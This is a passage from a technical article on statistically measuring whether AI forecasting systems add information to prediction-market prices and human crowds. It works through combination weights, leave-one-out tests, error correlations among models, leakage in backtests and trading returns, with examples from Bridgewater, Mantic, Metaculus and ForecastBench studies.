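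Measured against the newer price, the superforecasters' edge is about 60% smaller. If their ΔLL shrank in proportion, it would fall from 0.09 to about 0.035 nats. This is a rough estimate, because edge and ΔLL needn't change together and the two analyses seem to use slightly different medians. (Adding a question can't reduce the sum of the superforecasters' squared errors, but the published averages imply that it fell.)

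The age of the price therefore probably explains more than half of the superforecasters' apparent contribution, but not all of it, because they still beat the due-date price. Many of them presumably answered before the due date, so this comparison may be slightly unfair to them. An advantage of 0.035 nats would be much larger than the models' 0.0012, but with 56 questions it might no longer be clearly different from zero.

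Most of the models were at a disadvantage. A model without search has no information about events after its training data ended, which may be months before the freeze date, while the price reflects news up to that date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with this by comparing each model with the market price on the model's own training cutoff date, which is a fairer test of how well the model reasons from the information it has. But someone making a decision today can see today's price, and a model with old information may add nothing to it, however well it reasons.

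Anyone could test the effect of timing directly by repeating the human and model regressions with the due-date price in place of the freeze value, since ForecastBench's public data include both. For people, the fairest reference would be the market price when each person submitted a forecast.

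## Tests of what a forecast adds to a combination

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve a forecast that combines the two. The weight it should get depends on how large its errors and the market's errors are, and on how strongly those errors are correlated.

### The best weight for two forecasts

Let a be the forecaster's error variance, b the market's, and c the covariance of the two errors, which is high when both miss in the same direction on the same questions. If a combined forecast gives the forecaster weight w and the market 1 − w, its error variance is

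w²a + (1 − w)²b + 2w(1 − w)c.

This is smallest when

w = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c).

A noisy copy reports the price plus some random error. It repeats the whole of the market's error, so c = b and its best weight is zero. An independent forecaster with twice the market's error variance has a = 2b and c = 0. It earns a weight of one third and cuts the combined error variance by a third. With b set to 1:

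| Forecaster | a | c | Best weight | Combined error variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copy of the price | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Less accurate, independent | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Less accurate, some shared error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| As accurate as the market, some shared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A forecaster can also get a weight of zero without copying anything. Suppose traders have read two reports on the budget and a system was given only one of them. The system disagrees with the price only because it lacks the second report, so its disagreement doesn't help predict the outcome. Here too, c = b. As with incremental log-likelihood, a weight of zero isn't evidence of echoing.

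We can measure the errors against actual outcomes, because the luck in the outcomes adds the same amount to a, b and c and cancels out of the formula. The denominator then equals the mean squared difference between the forecast and the price. Calling that D, the formula becomes

w = ½ + (b − a) / (2D),

where a and b are now ordinary Brier scores. The combination improves on the price by w²D. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the price therefore still deserves some weight, provided it is worse by less than D.

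### Bridgewater's combination with the market

The investment firm Bridgewater ran this kind of test on its own forecasting system and published the results in *AIA Forecaster*. The system forecasts each question ten times, with separate news searches each time. A supervising model then investigates where the forecasts disagree, and a final step extremizes the result.

Bridgewater took 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The system forecast each one as of five earlier dates, giving 1,610 questions. Bridgewater then found the weights on the system's forecast and the market price that gave their combination the best Brier score, requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It did the same for ForecastBench's original 76 market questions.

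| Questions | System's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Weight on the system | Combination's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid markets (1,610) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

On the liquid markets, the system did worse than the price but received a third of the weight, and the combination beat both. The formula above then gives a D of about 0.045, which is a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. If disagreements of that size had been random, the system's Brier score would have been about 0.156. Its actual score of 0.126 suggests that it often disagreed with the price in the right direction. The combination improved on the price by 0.005, twice the expected gain from correctly moving a 50% price to 55%.

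The published 95% interval for the system's weight is 0.12 to 0.47. The market's interval, 0.53 to 0.80, implies 0.20 to 0.47 for the system, so one of the limits is probably a mistake. Both versions exclude zero. But five forecasts of the same market all depend on one outcome, and Bridgewater doesn't say whether it kept them together when it resampled the data to calculate the interval. If it treated them as independent, the correct interval could be up to about twice as wide as the published one, which might be enough to include zero.

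On ForecastBench, adding the market price to the system's forecasts seemed not to improve them, but the forecasts may have already included the price. The system scored 0.075, the same score Bridgewater reports for a version with the price in its prompt. The version without the price scored 0.085.

The weight can be misleading because a partial echo can get a larger weight than the research behind it would get alone. If a system moves its estimate halfway to the price before publishing it, its best weight doubles, although the combined forecast stays the same. The improvement over the price, w²D, also stays the same.

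ForecastBench's price was probably out of date as well. The Vaticinus preprint gives the freeze value a score of 0.131 on 56 of these questions. If the other 20, most of them unresolved, added almost nothing to the total, the average over all 76 is 0.097. On the same assumption, Dominus's score for the due-date price, 0.1003 on 57 of the questions, averages to 0.075 over all 76. If this rough estimate is right, a program that looked up the market price on the due date would have scored about as well as Bridgewater's system.

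### Leaks, prices and the live test

The liquid-market result comes from a backtest on past events, so later information could have reached the system through its searches. Bridgewater estimates that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. Removing every result its checking program flagged barely changed the system's ForecastBench score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Bridgewater reports no such check for the liquid markets.

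A few leaks could matter there. When the system knows the outcome and has a third of the weight, the combination removes more than half of the price's squared error on that question. Knowing the outcome on about 8% of the questions would produce the whole 0.005 improvement, if the system's other disagreements with the price neither helped nor hurt. A search result can contain later information without revealing the outcome, so the 1.65% doesn't show that leaks produced the improvement. But Bridgewater called another model's result "a mirage". That model, gpt-oss-120b, beat the market with a Brier score of 0.1076, but its searches had leaked later information on 57% of the questions.

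The reference price was much more recent than on ForecastBench, but Bridgewater doesn't say what time it recorded the price. For each market, one of the five forecasts was dated the day before the market closed. If the price came from that morning and the news from that evening, the system had a useful advantage.

The system may also have found market prices through its searches. Bridgewater says it blocked the largest prediction markets' websites in some of its experiments, but a news story can still quote the odds. Finding a price matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because a forecast that copies the price already in the combination gets zero weight. A price found through search would improve the combination only if it were a later one or a better one from another market.

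A live test in August 2025 ruled out leaks. Bridgewater withheld prices, blocked the main market sites and forecast 250 open markets a night for a week. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system's Brier score on those was 0.1002 and the market's was 0.1111, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Bridgewater didn't publish a combined score. On the markets still open, the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by 23 points, so it wasn't simply echoing the price.

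### Why models without search add less

The Vaticinus preprint found that language models added almost no information to the price on ForecastBench, with an incremental log-likelihood of about 0.0012 nats. For prices near 50%, Bridgewater's improvement corresponds to about 0.01 nats, roughly eight times as much. The results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

Most of the models in the preprint had no search tool, so they lacked information that the traders had. Search made a large difference to Bridgewater's system. On the 64 live markets, its Brier score without search was 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

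The market prices may also have been easier to improve on. Bridgewater required at least 5,000 contracts traded, which at 50 cents each is only $2,500. A careful reader of the news could plausibly find mistakes in the price of such a small market.

The statistical methods also differed. Bridgewater used the price as it stood, whereas the preprint first corrected any systematic bias in it. Suppose a set of events is always priced at 40% but only 30% of them happen. A program that forecasts 10% for each would get a weight of one third in Bridgewater's test, because mixing 10% and 40% in those proportions gives 30%. It would get zero weight in the preprint's test, because the price would already have been corrected to 30%. Bridgewater could check for this effect by correcting the price in the same way before fitting the weights.

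### Leaving one forecaster out

In a larger group, we can measure a forecaster's contribution by removing it and seeing how much worse the combined forecast becomes. Suppose two systems copy the market's 36% for the budget and a third reports 48%, so the average is 40%. If the right probability is 45%, the average misses by 5 points. Removing the third system would increase the miss to 9 points, so its expected contribution is 0.09² − 0.05² = 0.0056. Removing one of the copiers instead would raise the average to 42% and reduce the miss to 3 points, so each copier's expected contribution is 0.03² − 0.05² = −0.0016.

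An organisation can calculate these contributions over many past questions and use them to weight future forecasts. David Budescu and Eva Chen's contribution weighting method drops forecasters whose average contribution isn't positive and weights the others in proportion to their contributions. A forecaster who always repeats the average of the others therefore gets no weight.

A forecaster's measured contribution depends on which others are in the group. If two systems have both found the rule about the second vote, removing either one does little harm because the other remains, so both can look dispensable. A system that copies the market price can also look very valuable in a group that doesn't otherwise include the price. To measure what forecasters add to the market, the organisation should include the price in the group.

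In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic applied a leave-one-out test to five language models, one of which Mantic had fine-tuned. The models forecast 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 bot tournament. The researchers averaged five forecasts per question and tried all 101 ways of dividing them among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

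They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. On a scale where answering 50% earns zero and perfect foresight earns 100, the losses were:

| Model removed | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Mantic's fine-tuned model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that one could replace the other.

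Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and consider the ranking more reliable than the exact numbers, but the ranking is uncertain too. If removing a model typically moves the team's forecast by 3 percentage points, then for forecasts near 50% it changes the score on one question by about 9 points. The average over 113 questions would then have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Grok 4's contribution would be about twice that standard error, and the other differences would be too small to interpret. They also chose the best team using the same questions they used to measure the losses.

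The group contained neither a market price nor Metaculus's community prediction, so the test shows which models added information to the other models, but not whether any of them added information to the crowd's forecast. If one model had found the market's odds and the others hadn't, it could have looked like the most independent model in the group.

### How similar are the models' errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different models make similar forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions without search. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models may have learned outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the questions where this seemed likely.

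Spiro calculates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula for the effective number of forecasters gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18. The figure of 1.3 is 1/0.77, the value the formula approaches as the number of such models grows.

However, the 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an outcome is surprising. Suppose two forecasters predict a long series of coin flips, and each typically misses the true probability of 50% by 20 points, independently of the other. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's own error adds 0.04, so their measured errors still have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

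Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the three models averaged 0.175. A rough correction assumes that nobody could have avoided the community's errors and removes that part from the models' errors. This leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models and an effective number of about 1.5. The models still overlap a lot, but not enough to treat them as a single forecaster.

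Some of the overlap may come from human opinion in the training data. Spiro sorted questions into five subject areas and compared the models' average errors in each with those of the Metaculus community. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Models could therefore have learned people's mistaken expectations from text without copying any particular forecast. But the correlation rests on only five subject areas, and it was −0.28 on questions that resolved after the release.

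People might also have started to echo the models. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts. Nearly all of this shift could be explained by both sets of forecasts being closer to the eventual outcome. The remaining effect was small and uncertain (0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). If people do start to rely on models, averaging human and model forecasts will count some of the same evidence twice.

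### Combining a model with a person

The weight formula requires a record of past outcomes, which someone using a new model may not have. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies when a person can safely give such a model any weight. In the notation above, with the person replacing the market, D can be measured without outcomes by comparing the two sets of forecasts, but b − c depends on outcomes. A small weight is guaranteed to help, on average, only if b − c is positive even under the person's most pessimistic plausible assumptions.

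For example, suppose D is 0.045 and the person is confident that b − c is at least 0.005. Any weight below 2 × 0.005/0.045, or 22%, will then improve the forecast on average. If b − c might be zero, any weight could make the forecast worse. When the errors tend to go in opposite directions, c is negative, so b − c is certainly positive. The model can help only a little when the errors are strongly shared.

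Byun and Wilder report a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of GPT-5 and human experts on ForecastBench. This number looks unreliable because the experts' mean squared error in the same table is 0.514, more than twice the error from answering 50% every time and far worse than the superforecasters' published scores on the benchmark. A mistake in the recorded outcomes could explain both the high error and the high correlation, because it would affect both sets of errors and push their correlation toward 1.

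Byun and Wilder's second dataset, which is more believable, covers 43 survey experiments in which people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.216, and adding the model's predictions reduced the mean squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00510. When Byun and Wilder told the model to be contrarian, its own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.338 and the combined error fell further, to 0.00490.

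This was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that produced a negative correlation, so chance may have contributed, and the result does not show that contrarian prompts generally help. A weight fitted to one subject can also fail on another. In predicting the results of experiments on immigration attitudes, a formula fitted to other topics had a mean squared error about six times that of a formula fitted to the same topic.

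### Trading returns

Trading is another way to test whether a forecast adds information to the price. Suppose a system buys contracts in proportion to how far its forecast is above the price, and sells in the same proportion when its forecast is below. If the budget contract trades at 36 cents, the system might buy 90 contracts at a forecast of 45% but only 10 at a forecast of 37%. Its average profit before costs is proportional to b − c, the numerator of the weight formula, so it makes money on average exactly when the formula gives its forecast a positive weight. A system that echoes the price never trades, so it earns nothing.

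Bridgewater's weight of 0.33 and typical disagreement of 21 points imply a profit of about 7 cents per contract. A profit that large should be hard to find in a busy market, so it is a reason to suspect thin trading or leaked information. *AIA Forecaster* notes that its calculations ignore transaction costs, which a real trader would have to pay.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), includes trading returns among its measures. It takes events from prediction markets and gives every model the same news sources, latest prices and trading volumes. Any model can therefore rank well on accuracy by copying the price, but copying earns no trading returns. Because the models don't do their own research, the benchmark mostly tests whether they can interpret the news better than traders have. Yang and colleagues report "promising market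 returns" for many models, but found that the models absorbed new information more slowly than the markets did as events approached resolution.

Trading costs can hide what a forecast adds to a combination. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices add up to 3 cents a contract, a system that correctly believes a 36-cent contract is worth 38 cents shouldn't buy it. The system then earns the same as one that echoes the price, even though its forecast would improve the combination. Forecasting skill and trading skill can differ in other ways too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 forecasting competition as a case that showed the difference between accurate predictions and profitable decisions.

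A published price may also apply to only a few contracts. For example, 20 budget contracts might be for sale at 36 cents each and the next 100 at 41 cents. A simulation that buys all 120 at 36 cents would overstate the system's profit by $5. If each contract were worth 45 cents, the simulation would show an expected profit of $10.80 instead of $5.80.

Luck also affects returns, though less than it affects a comparison of Brier scores. If a forecast of 45% is correct and the market price is 36%, the average profit reaches twice its standard error after about 120 independent bets, while the difference in Brier scores takes about 490 questions. Cheap contracts need more bets. If a contract costs 2 cents and the right probability is 4%, buyers double their money on average but lose their whole stake on 96% of bets, and they need about 380 independent bets to reach the same threshold. Prophet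 Arena's 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets, about 53 per event, and markets on the same event are often closely related, so bets on them are often not independent. One winning longshot could therefore put a model at the top of a table of returns even if its forecasts were no better than the market's.
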